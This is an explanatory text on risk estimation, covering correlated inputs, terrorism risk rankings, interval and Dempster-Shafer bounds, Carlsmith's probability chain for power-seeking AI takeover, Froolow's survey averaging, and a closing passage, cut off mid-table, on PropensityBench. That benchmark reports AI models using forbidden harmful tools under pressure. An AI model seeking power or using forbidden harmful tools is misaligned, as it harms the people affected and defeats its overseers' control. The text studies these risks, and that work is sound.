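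In Clemen and Reilly's example, the owner of a hypothetical airline has to decide whether to buy a used aircraft. Its profit depends on four uncertain quantities, such as the ticket price and the hours flown. A simulation that includes the correlations between them gives an expected profit of $12,417 and a standard deviation of $20,206. Omitting the correlations barely changes the expected profit but raises the standard deviation to $23,628. Clemen and Reilly then moved each nonzero correlation up or down by 0.25, the average error in students' estimates of correlations. In half of the 76 valid combinations, the expected profit was within 7 percent of the original and the standard deviation within 13 percent.

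That reassurance depends on the inputs having narrow distributions. The middle 80 percent of the distribution for hours flown covers only a factor of two. If two lognormal inputs each had a 90 percent range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, an error of 0.25 in the correlation of their logarithms would change the mean of their product by a factor of 1.6. With ranges from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, the same error would change the mean by a factor of 7.

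The shape of each distribution may deserve more attention than the correlation. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) found that shape often affected the results of a risk assessment more than correlation did. Shape also has the larger effect in the running example. If the analyst gives both factors uniform distributions over their original ranges, mean propensity becomes 5 in 100,000 and mean capability becomes 0.505, so the expected number of incidents rises elevenfold, from 23 to 253. Perfect correlation between the original distributions only triples the expected number. With uniform distributions, perfect correlation raises it by about a third, from 253 to 335.

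Despite this comparison, an analyst still has to consider correlation. The uniform distribution is a poor choice for a propensity of unknown order of magnitude, so an analyst can usually rule it out. A strong correlation between two estimates from the same source may be much harder to rule out.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

Many organisations use threat products to decide which sites to protect, so ranking the sites in the wrong order may be worse than getting a number wrong. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticises the formula for failing to adjust for correlations among its components. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) claims that these correlations can reverse the formula's rankings, and that one small example is enough to prove it.

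Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a group has recruited an insider at port A. If it has, there is a 20 percent chance of an attack and an 80 percent chance that an attack would succeed. If it has not, both chances are zero. At port B, the chance of an attack is known to be 10 percent and the chance of success 60 percent. The correct risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percent, at port A and 6 percent at port B. Multiplying the average figures for port A, 10 percent and 40 percent, gives only 4 percent, which wrongly makes port B look more dangerous.

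Brown and Cox also argue that analysts often cannot give valid probabilities for an attacker's actions, because attackers know things that analysts do not. Suppose one of ten gates is weak, and an attack there would succeed 90 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent at the others. An analyst who cannot tell which gate is weak would average across all ten and estimate an 18 percent chance of success. If the attacker knows which gate is weak and attacks there, the chance is 90 percent.

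Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox were criticizing, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that nobody can account for knowledge they lack. Their answer is only partly right in the gate example. An analyst who suspects that the attacker knows the weak gate can include that in the joint distribution and get 90 percent without knowing which gate it is. But all ten gates would still look equally dangerous to the analyst, so the calculation could not show where to put a guard.

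Cox proposes modeling the attacker's choice instead of assigning a fixed probability to the attack. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then picks the defense for which that response is least bad for the defender. Such a model can represent an attacker who moves to another gate when a guard appears. It also has uncertain inputs, including what the attacker wants and knows.

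## Intervals and bounds for intent

Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often a valve fails, and their estimate has no effect on the valve. An attacker chooses whether and where to strike, and may react to the analysis. Some critics conclude that no probability distribution for intent is credible, however wide the analyst makes it.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who sees the list might skip the top two, expecting strong defenses, and the bottom two, expecting to fail, and carry out the third. The top two attacks then have no chance of happening. A less confident attacker might attempt whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed. Any list would then turn out to be right, even one from a random number generator.

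Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker can also do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides initially agree that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each of them. On these probabilities, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should protect against B.

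But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would succeed. There is a 60 percent chance that it would, in which case the attacker carries out B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which still has a 30 percent chance of succeeding. Protecting only against B leaves 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000 expected deaths. Protecting against both leaves (0.6 + 0.12) × 200,000, or 144,000.

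| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, protecting against B | Expected deaths, protecting against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would succeed, choosing A if both would | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The probability of attack A is 0 in the top row, 0.4 in the middle row and 0.3 in the bottom row, and all three values are consistent with everything the defender knows. Brown and Cox call such a collection an uncertainty set. They recommend the defense whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting against both attacks.

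### The exchange with Ezell

Ezell and four colleagues argued in 2010 that every probability, whether of an earthquake or a terrorist's choice, depends on the analyst's state of knowledge. Ezell and Collins (2011) answered the criticism in *Letter to the Editor*. In the passages that Brown and Cox quote in their rejoinder, Ezell and Collins object that toy examples do not prove that the proposed methods would scale up to real terrorism analysis. They also object to the suggestion that intelligence analysts do worse than random guessing, citing a conflict-forecasting program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision.

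Brown and Cox reply by citing O'Brien's evaluation of that program, which found that a naive model based on past conflict and a few fixed traits, such as population size, came close to meeting the standards. But a model that uses only past conflict will miss every new outbreak, which is what a threat analyst most needs to predict. Their answer on scaling is weaker, because a small counterexample to the old formula doesn't show that the replacement works for thousands of targets.

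A defender could still use probabilities in this example. Let q be the defender's probability that the attacker can test B, and suppose that the attacker otherwise learns nothing. Protecting against B leaves 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths and protecting against both leaves 120,000 + 24,000q, so protecting against both is better if q is above 62.5 percent. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn, for instance with decision trees. They also grant that the case for personal probabilities "seems impeccable for a single decisionmaker". They doubt that it holds when a decision-maker must take q from experts who disagree and whose figures nobody can check.

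### Multiplying ranges

An analyst who will not commit to a distribution can multiply ranges instead. If neither factor can be negative, the lowest product comes from the two lowest values and the highest from the two highest. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, asked a mailing list of risk analysts about the product of two factors, one between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5, with nothing else known about them. About two-thirds of the 55 people who replied gave the range 0.06 to 0.2.

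Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation with uniform distributions. If the factors are independent, that method gives the product only an 11 percent chance of exceeding 0.16. This low figure comes entirely from the choice of distributions. Nothing in the problem makes true values of 0.4 and 0.5 unlikely, and their product is 0.2.

Ferson concedes that his argument treats probability as a frequency, while most theorists treat it as a degree of belief. A uniform distribution may describe someone's beliefs perfectly well. He replies that public-health analyses should not mix an analyst's beliefs with evidence. His reply seems right for an agency that must justify its figures to people with other opinions, but less compelling for a company deciding what to do with its own money.

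### Darby's terrorist attack

A range alone omits whatever the analyst knows about which values are more likely. Darby keeps some of that knowledge by putting weights on several ranges, a method from the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence. In his example of a deliberate attack, he gives the yearly frequency a weight of 0.1 on the range 0.0001 to 0.1 and 0.9 on 0.001 to 0.01. He gives the chance of success a weight of 0.3 on the range 0.1 to 0.9 and 0.7 on 0.3 to 0.5. The mean number of deaths is 4,000.

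For each factor, the lowest possible mean comes from weighting the low ends, and the highest from weighting the high ends:

- Frequency: 0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00091, and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019
- Chance of success: 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24, and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62

The expected loss is therefore between 0.87 deaths a year (0.00091 × 0.24 × 4,000) and 47.12 deaths a year (0.019 × 0.62 × 4,000). More than half of the highest mean frequency comes from the wide range, though it has only a tenth of the weight.

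The table pairs the ranges to show what the evidence suggests about the risk. It keeps the number of deaths fixed at 4,000 and, like the calculation above, treats the evidence about the two factors as independent.

| Attacks per year | Chance of success | Weight | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 360 |
| 0.0001 to 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.12 to 200 |
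| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.4 to 36 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.2 to 20 |

Dempster-Shafer theory assigns each claim a belief and a plausibility, and the claim's probability lies between them. Belief is the total weight of the ranges that lie entirely within the claim, and plausibility is the total weight of those that overlap it at all. Only the bottom row's range lies entirely above 1 death a year, but all four ranges extend above it, so the claim that the loss exceeds 1 has a belief of 0.63 and a plausibility of 1. For a loss above 100, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.10. Darby's example is a coin that might be two-headed or two-tailed, for which heads has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. For a fair coin, both are 0.5.

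Darby's earthquake calculation, which used ordinary distributions, gave a mean of 0.12 deaths a year and a 5 percent chance of more than 0.27. The attack's figures are higher because its inputs are different, not because the method changed. Its chance of success alone is at least eight times the earthquake's mean failure probability of 0.03. The two results can therefore be compared only in form. The earthquake calculation gives a single mean and a probability for every level of risk, while the attack calculation gives a range of means, with no basis for favoring either end.

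### Two curves instead of one

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to do this for whole distributions. A cumulative curve gives, for each value, the probability that a factor is at or below it. In probability bounds analysis, the analyst draws an upper and a lower curve, together called a probability box, and claims only that the true curve lies between them. The curves coincide if the analyst is sure of the distribution, and they form a rectangle if the analyst knows only a range.

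To multiply two independent factors, a computer cuts each box into thin slices, each with a small probability and a range of values. It then combines every slice of one factor with every slice of the other, as the table does with Darby's ranges. The low ends of the products form one cumulative curve, and the high ends form the other.

Suppose the hypothetical company trusts its log-uniform distribution for capability, but knows only that propensity is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. At the lowest propensity, the average number of incidents over 10 million runs is at most 0.1. At the highest, the average exceeds 100 whenever capability is above 0.1, which has a 50 percent chance. The chance that the average exceeds 100 is therefore between 0 and 50 percent, compared with 6 percent when propensity is log-uniform and independent of capability.

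Correlation could not widen these bounds, because the range already allows propensity to vary with capability in any way. Ferson and colleagues point out that dependence between two inputs usually doesn't matter when one is only a range.

### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

Dependence does matter when the analyst has a probability or a distribution for both factors. In the simplest case, the factors are two events. Suppose an intruder gets in only if a camera fails, which has a probability of 0.3, and the guard is away, which has a probability of 0.2. If the events are independent, they occur together with probability 0.06. If the analyst knows nothing about how they are related, the limits are

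max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

where a and b are the two probabilities. Both events cannot happen more often than the rarer one, so the upper limit is 0.2. The chance reaches that limit if, for example, the camera is always off when the guard is away. The lower limit is 0, because the camera might fail only when the guard is there. It rises above 0 only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, which forces the events to overlap.

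Partial knowledge of how the two events are related narrows the range. If the analyst is sure that neither event makes the other less likely, the chance of both is between 0.06 and 0.2. If the analyst is sure that neither makes the other more likely, it is between 0 and 0.06. The gap between the independent estimate and the upper bound grows quickly with more events. Five safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together 1 time in 100,000 if they are independent, but could do so as often as 1 time in 10 if they are not.

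For factors with whole distributions, a computer applies the same limits at every point along the curves. In the running example, the upper limit on the chance that the average number of incidents exceeds 100 is simple enough to work out by hand. Capability is at most 1, so the average exceeds 100 only if propensity is above 1 in 100,000. That has a probability of 25 percent, so no form of dependence can give a higher chance. The chance reaches 25 percent if the top quarter of propensities is always paired with the top quarter of capabilities (0.32 to 1) in reverse order, so that the highest propensity goes with a capability of 0.32.

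Perfect correlation gives only 17 percent, because it pairs the highest capabilities with propensities that were already high enough. An analyst who tries every correlation from −1 to 1 can therefore miss the worst case. Ferson finds the same with two narrow lognormal factors. The chance that their product exceeds 14 is 6.5 percent if they are independent and could be twice that if they are strongly correlated, but if their dependence is unknown, the limits are 0 and 25 percent. Each copula would give one answer between those limits.

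### What wide ranges can still decide

Ranges for threat products are often too wide to be of much use. If the company keeps only the end points for propensity and capability, the expected number of incidents is between 0.001 and 1,000, and the chance of at least one is between 0.1 percent and almost 100 percent. To be certain that the expected number is no more than 1, the company would have to stop after 10,000 runs. With its original distributions, it could allow about 430,000 runs.

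A range also depends on judgment, as do Darby's weights. Its end points imply certainty that the true value lies between them, which is a strong claim about an adversary nobody has identified. Ranges avoid the unsupported detail of a full distribution, but an end point that is wrong by a factor of ten shifts that end of the result by the same factor.

Some decisions depend on only one end of the range. If a security measure is worth its cost when it prevents at least 0.5 expected deaths a year, Darby's range of 0.87 to 47.12 justifies a measure that would stop the attack entirely. If the measure is worth its cost only when it prevents more than 10, the range does not show whether it is justified.

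Options can sometimes be ranked even when their risk ranges overlap. Suppose two ports face the same unknown attack frequency, between 0.01 and 0.1 a year, and an attack would succeed 40 percent of the time at the first and 60 percent at the second. Their risks are 0.004 to 0.04 and 0.006 to 0.06 successful attacks a year, which largely overlap. Because the frequency is the same for both, the second port always has one and a half times the risk of the first. Ferson and colleagues warn that interval arithmetic gives needlessly wide results when an uncertain quantity appears more than once, and recommend rearranging the calculation so that it appears only once. Here, dividing one risk by the other cancels the frequency altogether. The cancellation is valid only if the ports share a frequency, which they would not if the attacker preferred the easier target.

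When the options cannot be ranked this way, the choice depends on how cautious the decision-maker wants to be. Darby recommends that defenders rank attacks by the plausibility of the worst outcome. He expects attackers to rank by belief, because special-forces teams that play the adversary in exercises drop any plan they are not confident will succeed. Brown and Cox's worst-case rule is similarly cautious, but protecting against both attacks doubles the expected deaths, from 60,000 to 120,000, if the attacker turns out to have learned nothing.

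Ranges can also show when more intelligence would be worthless. Brown and Cox consider an attacker whose research could only move B's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's from 0.3 to 0.25 or 0.35. B remains the attacker's better choice in every combination, so the defender should protect against B and would gain nothing by learning what the attacker found.

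## Which summary number a decision needs

Most decisions need a single number, and there are several ways to get one from a distribution, so two analysts can agree on the distribution and still disagree about the risk. In a 2022 dispute about AI catastrophe, for example, the risk came out as 1.6, 9.65 or 18.7 percent, depending on how the analyst averaged 42 people's answers to one survey.

### Carlsmith's chain

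The dispute began with a product of point estimates. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He divided this outcome into six claims and gave each one a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy (65 percent).
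2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80 percent).
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do seek it but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
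6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The six figures multiply to 5.1 percent, and Carlsmith reported about 5 percent in April 2021. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Whether AI systems seek power depends on their propensity, and whether they succeed depends on their capability, so Carlsmith's chain of probabilities is a capability-times-intent estimate with extra factors. Each probability is conditional on the earlier claims, so multiplying them is valid however strongly the events depend on one another. But each is a single best guess, and Carlsmith called the total "highly-unstable".

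### Froolow's survey

A health economist who writes as Froolow applied the method of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* to this chain in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). The essay was an entry in a contest by the Future Fund, a charitable fund, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent once somebody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It would have treated a figure below 3 percent as a major change.

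The Fund's question was conditional on AGI being invented and covered only systems that escape human control. Froolow therefore ran a new survey that left out Carlsmith's claim about feasibility and added a stage in which nobody deliberately gives the system a catastrophic task. The 42 respondents came from three online communities that often discuss AI risk, and 14 of them considered themselves at least marginally expert.

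A spreadsheet then generated 5,000 synthetic forecasts by the method Sandberg and colleagues had used to combine published estimates. It drew the answer to each question separately, so one forecast could combine answers from six different people.

The risk was below 1 percent in 33.2 percent of the forecasts, below 3 percent in about half, and above 35 percent in 7.6 percent. Froolow explains that high and low answers do not cancel out in a product of probabilities. For example, four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent. A sixth answer would lower that figure, or leave it unchanged if it were 100 percent.

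The arithmetic mean of the forecasts was 9.65 percent, while Froolow's headline figure of 1.6 percent is their geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). To calculate this mean, the analyst multiplies the odds of all the forecasts, takes the nth root, where n is the number of forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, probabilities of 50 and 99 percent have odds of 1 and 99. The product of these odds is 99, and its square root is 9.95, which corresponds to a probability of 91 percent. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 74.5 percent.

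Froolow concluded that the risk was almost ten times lower than most experts thought, but stressed that the whole distribution mattered more than the 1.6 percent figure.

### Where the reduction came from

The essay compares 1.6 percent with 18.7 percent, the product of the average answers to the six questions. Figures that Froolow worked out in reply to readers show that much of the gap comes from switching between kinds of average rather than from taking uncertainty into account.

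| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Mix the respondents' answers, then take the arithmetic mean of the products | 9.65% |
| Mix the respondents' answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each respondent's answers together, then take the arithmetic mean of the products | 17.3% |
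| Keep each respondent's answers together, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Ask for the overall risk directly, then take the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |

The 9.74 and 9.65 percent figures are nearly equal because the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means. The drop from 18.7 to 9.74 percent comes entirely from how the answers to each question were averaged. Many answers were high, and the geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers close to 100 percent.

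Mixing the respondents' answers also has a large effect, lowering the arithmetic mean from 17.3 to 9.65 percent. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 percent for all six stages and another gives 99 percent. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If the analyst mixes their answers, the mean at each stage is 54.5 percent, and the mean of the products is 2.6 percent.

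The survey had a milder version of this pattern. Ten of the 42 respondents (24 percent) gave at least one answer below 10 percent, and together they gave 19 such answers. Randomly mixing respondents' answers spreads those 19 across more forecasts, so at least 37 percent of the synthetic forecasts contain one. Froolow accepted that correlated answers were the method's biggest weakness and estimated that they might have roughly halved the result. A reader pointed out that mixing is reasonable if the correlation reflects errors of reasoning, such as general optimism, but not if the stages really are connected.

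The last two rows of the table use the same people and the same kind of average, yet the risk is ten times as high when respondents state it directly as when the analyst multiplies their six answers. Some respondents must have given answers that imply a much lower risk than they believe. One reader suggested that people do not fully take the earlier stages into account, or stay near 50 percent because anything else feels overconfident. Six answers of 50 percent multiply to 1.6 percent, so someone with no firm opinion about any stage can appear very confident that there will be no catastrophe.

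The headline figure also depends heavily on a few respondents. It rose from 1.6 percent to about 7 percent when Froolow removed the most extreme answers at a reader's suggestion.

### Fair odds for one event

Several readers accepted the distribution but rejected 1.6 percent as a summary of it. A catastrophe of this kind happens once or not at all, and fair betting odds for a single event depend on the arithmetic mean, however wide the distribution is.

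One reader illustrated this with two coin tosses. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, you toss a second coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time, and if it lands tails, you toss one that lands heads 1 percent of the time. The chance that the second toss is heads is 50 percent. The geometric mean of 99 and 1 percent is 9.9 percent, and the same method gives 9.9 percent for tails, although one of the two has to happen.

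Froolow answered that the essay had averaged odds, not probabilities. The odds in this example are 99 and 1/99, whose geometric mean is 1, so that method also gives 50 percent and the example doesn't count against it. A less symmetrical example does. Suppose your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1 or 49 percent. The arithmetic mean is 25 percent, and the geometric mean of odds gives 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20, or $5 on average. Someone who used 9 percent would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

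Another reader made the point with Froolow's own results. If there is a 7.6 percent chance that the risk is above 35 percent, those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percent, to the overall probability, so it cannot be 1.6 percent.

The Drake calculation is different because it estimates the chance that a count with an unknown average is zero. Each value in Froolow's distribution is already the probability of the event in question, so the only remaining step is to average them.

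The spread would matter if there were several chances of catastrophe. Froolow notes that the model assumes only one AGI, although containing one system does not guarantee containing the next. Suppose ten systems share the same unknown risk, which is equally likely to be 1 or 19 percent, and the systems fail independently once that risk is fixed. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 49 percent. If the risk were known to be 10 percent for each system, that chance would be 65 percent. Uncertainty does lower the result here, for the same reason as in the Drake equation.

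### When the numbers are opinions

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for pooling the opinions of several forecasters. Froolow points out that the arithmetic mean treats 99 and 99.99 percent as almost the same answer, although the odds for the second are about 100 times as high. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if new evidence leads every forecaster to double their odds, the pooled odds double too, which is not generally true when their probabilities are pooled with an arithmetic mean.

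The 1 and 99 percent in the coin example describe two possible states of the world, rather than opinions, and the person betting knows how likely each state is. Some of Froolow's critics therefore accepted the geometric mean of odds as a reasonable default for pooling the forecasts of well-informed peers, but rejected it for summarizing the final distribution. One proposed using it to pool the forecasters' answers to each question, then putting a distribution around each pooled answer, multiplying the distributions, and taking the arithmetic mean of the result. For the survey, this method gives 18.7 percent if the pooled answers are used as the means of those distributions. It gives somewhat less if they are used as the medians, because a wide distribution around a high probability extends further below its median than above it, which pulls the mean down.

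Froolow weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds but saw no principled reason to insist on it. There is a case for pooling the survey answers this way because they are opinions. But most of the 5,000 synthetic forecasts combine answers from different people, so they represent nobody's opinion. The case for pooling therefore supports the 23.2 percent that respondents gave directly much better than the 1.6 percent from the synthetic forecasts.

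### When the spread should change a decision

Froolow also argued that the spread matters for choosing what to do, whichever average is correct. Suppose you buy a house in an area where houses have, on average, a 10 percent chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that the houses wired by one bad local electrician have a 50 percent chance and the others have a 1 percent chance. The right response depends on which group your house is in.

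We can use invented costs to estimate what the builder's remark is worth. A fire would cost $200,000, and rewiring the house costs $15,000 and lowers the risk to 1 percent. If you don't know who wired it, your expected cost over the coming year is $20,000 if you do nothing and $17,000 if you rewire, so rewiring is the better choice. An average risk of 10 percent implies that the bad electrician wired about 18 percent of the houses. If you could find out whether yours is one of them, you would rewire only if it was, and your expected cost would fall to about $4,800. That reduction of about $12,000 is the value of information, the amount by which learning something before you choose lowers your expected cost. If every house had the same 10 percent risk, the mean would not change, but finding out who did the wiring would be worth nothing.

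Froolow similarly argues that preparing for an average level of AI risk might suit neither a high-risk world nor a low-risk one. In a high-risk world, governments might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to prevent a catastrophe. In a low-risk world, they could treat the danger more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a large response if something goes wrong. Froolow therefore recommends spending much more on finding out which world we live in.

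The difficulty is that an analyst can split the same overall risk in many ways. One reader imagined a 10 percent chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a series of urns. A first draw decides which urn you use, and a second draw takes the ball. All three of these arrangements give 10 percent:

- a 50 percent chance of an urn with a risk of 9.9 percent, and a 50 percent chance of one with 10.1 percent
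- a 50 percent chance of 19 percent, and a 50 percent chance of 1 percent
- a 10 percent chance of 99.1 percent, and a 90 percent chance of 0.1 percent

In the last arrangement, the first draw nearly settles the outcome, so you have more to gain from influencing which urn you get than in any other arrangement. If you can affect only the second draw, you can do little to reduce the risk. The split informs a decision only if it separates things the decision-maker cannot control and shows what an action would achieve in each case.

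We can't tell from Froolow's survey which kind of split it measured. Suppose a quarter of experts say safe AGI is easy to build and three-quarters say it is nearly impossible. This could mean the difficulty is already fixed and safety work will change little. It could also mean AGI will be safe if only well-funded developers can build it, and unsafe if anyone can. In that case, policy might influence who can build it, so safety work could be valuable even though the survey answers are the same.

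The spread of survey answers also differs from each respondent's own uncertainty. One person may believe that humanity's survival depends on a single event equivalent to a coin toss. Another may think it equally likely that building safe AI is very easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 percent chance. Both would answer 50 percent. A survey of people like the first would therefore produce the same distribution of answers as a survey of people like the second, although research into how hard the problem is would be useful only to the second group.

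### Changing the structure of the model

Uncertainty about each stage lowers the median risk when a catastrophe requires every stage to go wrong, and raises it when survival requires every stage to go right. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, each with a probability that is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The risk is then 1 percent with probability 1/4, 9 percent with probability 1/2, and 81 percent with probability 1/4, so its median is 9 percent and its mean is 25 percent. If survival instead requires two independent successes with those same probabilities, the median risk is 91 percent and the mean is 75 percent. Using 50 percent for each stage gives the correct mean risk in both cases.

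The AI researcher Nate Soares argues that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Others reply that humanity has survived earlier dangers without meeting a fixed list of conditions. They disagree about how catastrophe would happen, so using wider distributions for Carlsmith's six claims cannot settle the question.

In 2023, developers on an AI risk modeling project rebuilt Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities in Analytica, Lumina's decision-analysis software. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of the people whom Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, asked to review his report. The model can also put a distribution around each probability. The logarithm of the odds follows a bell curve, which keeps every value between 0 and 100 percent. As these distributions widen around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.75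 percent while the mean hardly moves, so the developers called the apparent reduction in risk an illusion.

They also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers for each claim. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15 percent, but multiplying the fitted distributions gave a median of about 1 percent. Like Froolow's spreadsheet, the model treats the answers to different questions as independent. It also lets users give weight to broader arguments outside the chain, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom or the way humans displaced other species.

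Questions about the chain itself are hard to answer. Participants in a workshop on the model noted that safe AI systems might exist alongside dangerous ones even if Carlsmith's third claim is true. A respondent estimating the probability of the fourth claim has to average over worlds where safe systems help with defense, worlds where early accidents have prompted a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appears without warning. The participants also thought $1 trillion of damage was an unnatural intermediate stage, since some takeovers might happen quietly or by legal means.

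In a second 2023 essay, Froolow examined a different structural assumption. Carlsmith's chain doesn't account for when events happen, but an AI catastrophe can happen only if nothing else ends the danger first. Froolow's model is a race between an AI catastrophe, a catastrophe from another cause, and a complete solution to making AI safe. It fixes each stage's probability at its mean and draws the dates at random from the 2022 survey responses. This lowers the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

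The reduction comes from replacing point estimates of dates with distributions. The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for a solution was 2060. If we use only those medians, the solution arrives too late. But about a fifth of respondents expected it before the catastrophe, and the simulation includes that possibility. In a simpler case, suppose a catastrophe is due in 2055 and a solution is equally likely to arrive in 2040, 2060 or 2080. The median solution date is too late, but the solution has a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, which cuts the risk by a third.

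Part of the reduction does not make humanity safer, because in some runs another disaster comes first. Froolow also warned that the new model was not better than Carlsmith's for every purpose, since it treats safety as a single discovery and assumes that time is what limits progress toward it. Unlike the original chain, it can be used to estimate how much a delay would help. Inventing AGI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk in the model.

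All these estimates date from 2021 to 2023 and don't account for AI systems released since. More recent work on the method, including *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and the 2026 model by Anterola and colleagues, uses narrower chains for attacks that can recur, so researchers may eventually be able to correct their estimates with incident records. They can't check the probability that humanity permanently loses power in this way.

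### Choosing the number

A decision-maker estimating expected harm needs the arithmetic mean. If a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, it would lower the probability by about 1 percentage point using Froolow's arithmetic mean of 9.65 percent, but an analyst who wrongly used 1.6 percent would estimate a reduction of only 0.16 points. The choice of average changes the decision only if the measure's cost falls between the values of those two reductions. Froolow thinks many cheap safety measures would be worthwhile at either figure.

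A decision about a limit depends on the probability of exceeding it. If the company in the running example has enough staff to handle 100 incidents, it needs to know that the chance of having more than 100 is 6 percent, rather than the mean number of incidents. A limit on the risk itself is harder to apply. About half of Froolow's synthetic forecasts exceed 3 percent, but this share is the probability that the true risk exceeds 3 percent only if the forecasts represent possible states of the world. If they represent disagreement, it is only the share of mixed opinions that are above 3 percent.

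For a decision about research, the decision-maker needs to know which results would change the choice. Froolow looked for the question that best separates the low-risk forecasts from the high-risk ones. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, that question was whether humans could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. Experts and other respondents also differed most on this question. On average, experts gave such a system a 76 percent chance of succeeding, compared with 57 percent among all respondents. But a question that separates forecasts well has no practical value if every answer leads to the same policy or if no study could answer it.

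In the running example, a study's value depends on the choice the company faces. Suppose the hypothetical company can buy a safeguard that prevents every incident and costs as much as 10 incidents. With 23.3 incidents expected, it should buy. The propensity study described earlier would change that number to either 46 or 0.46, with equal probability. The company would buy the safeguard only after the first result, so its expected cost would be (10 + 0.46)/2, or 5.2 incidents, compared with 10 without the study. The study is therefore worth 4.8 incidents. The capability study, with possible results of 42 and 4.2, would be worth only 2.9.

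| Cost of the safeguard, in incidents | Value of the propensity study | Value of the capability study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

If the safeguard costs 3, the company should buy it regardless of the capability study's result, so that study has no value for this decision. If the safeguard costs 50, no result from either study would justify buying it.

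## Capability times propensity for an AI system's own misconduct

In the previous example, the company would learn for certain from the propensity study whether its system attempts the harmful act in more or less than 1 run in a million. Real studies are far less conclusive. Testers watch a system in artificial situations, often for no more than a few thousand runs, and have to infer how often it would attempt the act in ordinary use. Their estimate depends heavily on which situations they choose.

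### Rates with and without pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured how often 12 AI models would use a harmful tool that their instructions forbade. Each of the 979 scenarios gives the model a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool. The model is told that either tool would complete the task and what damage the harmful one would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the model can keep trying it, give up, or use the harmful tool. If the model doesn't use the harmful tool, it receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as tighter deadlines or the threat of bankruptcy. Running each scenario with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests.

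The table shows the share of scenarios in which a model used the harmful tool at some point.

| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmful tool with a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
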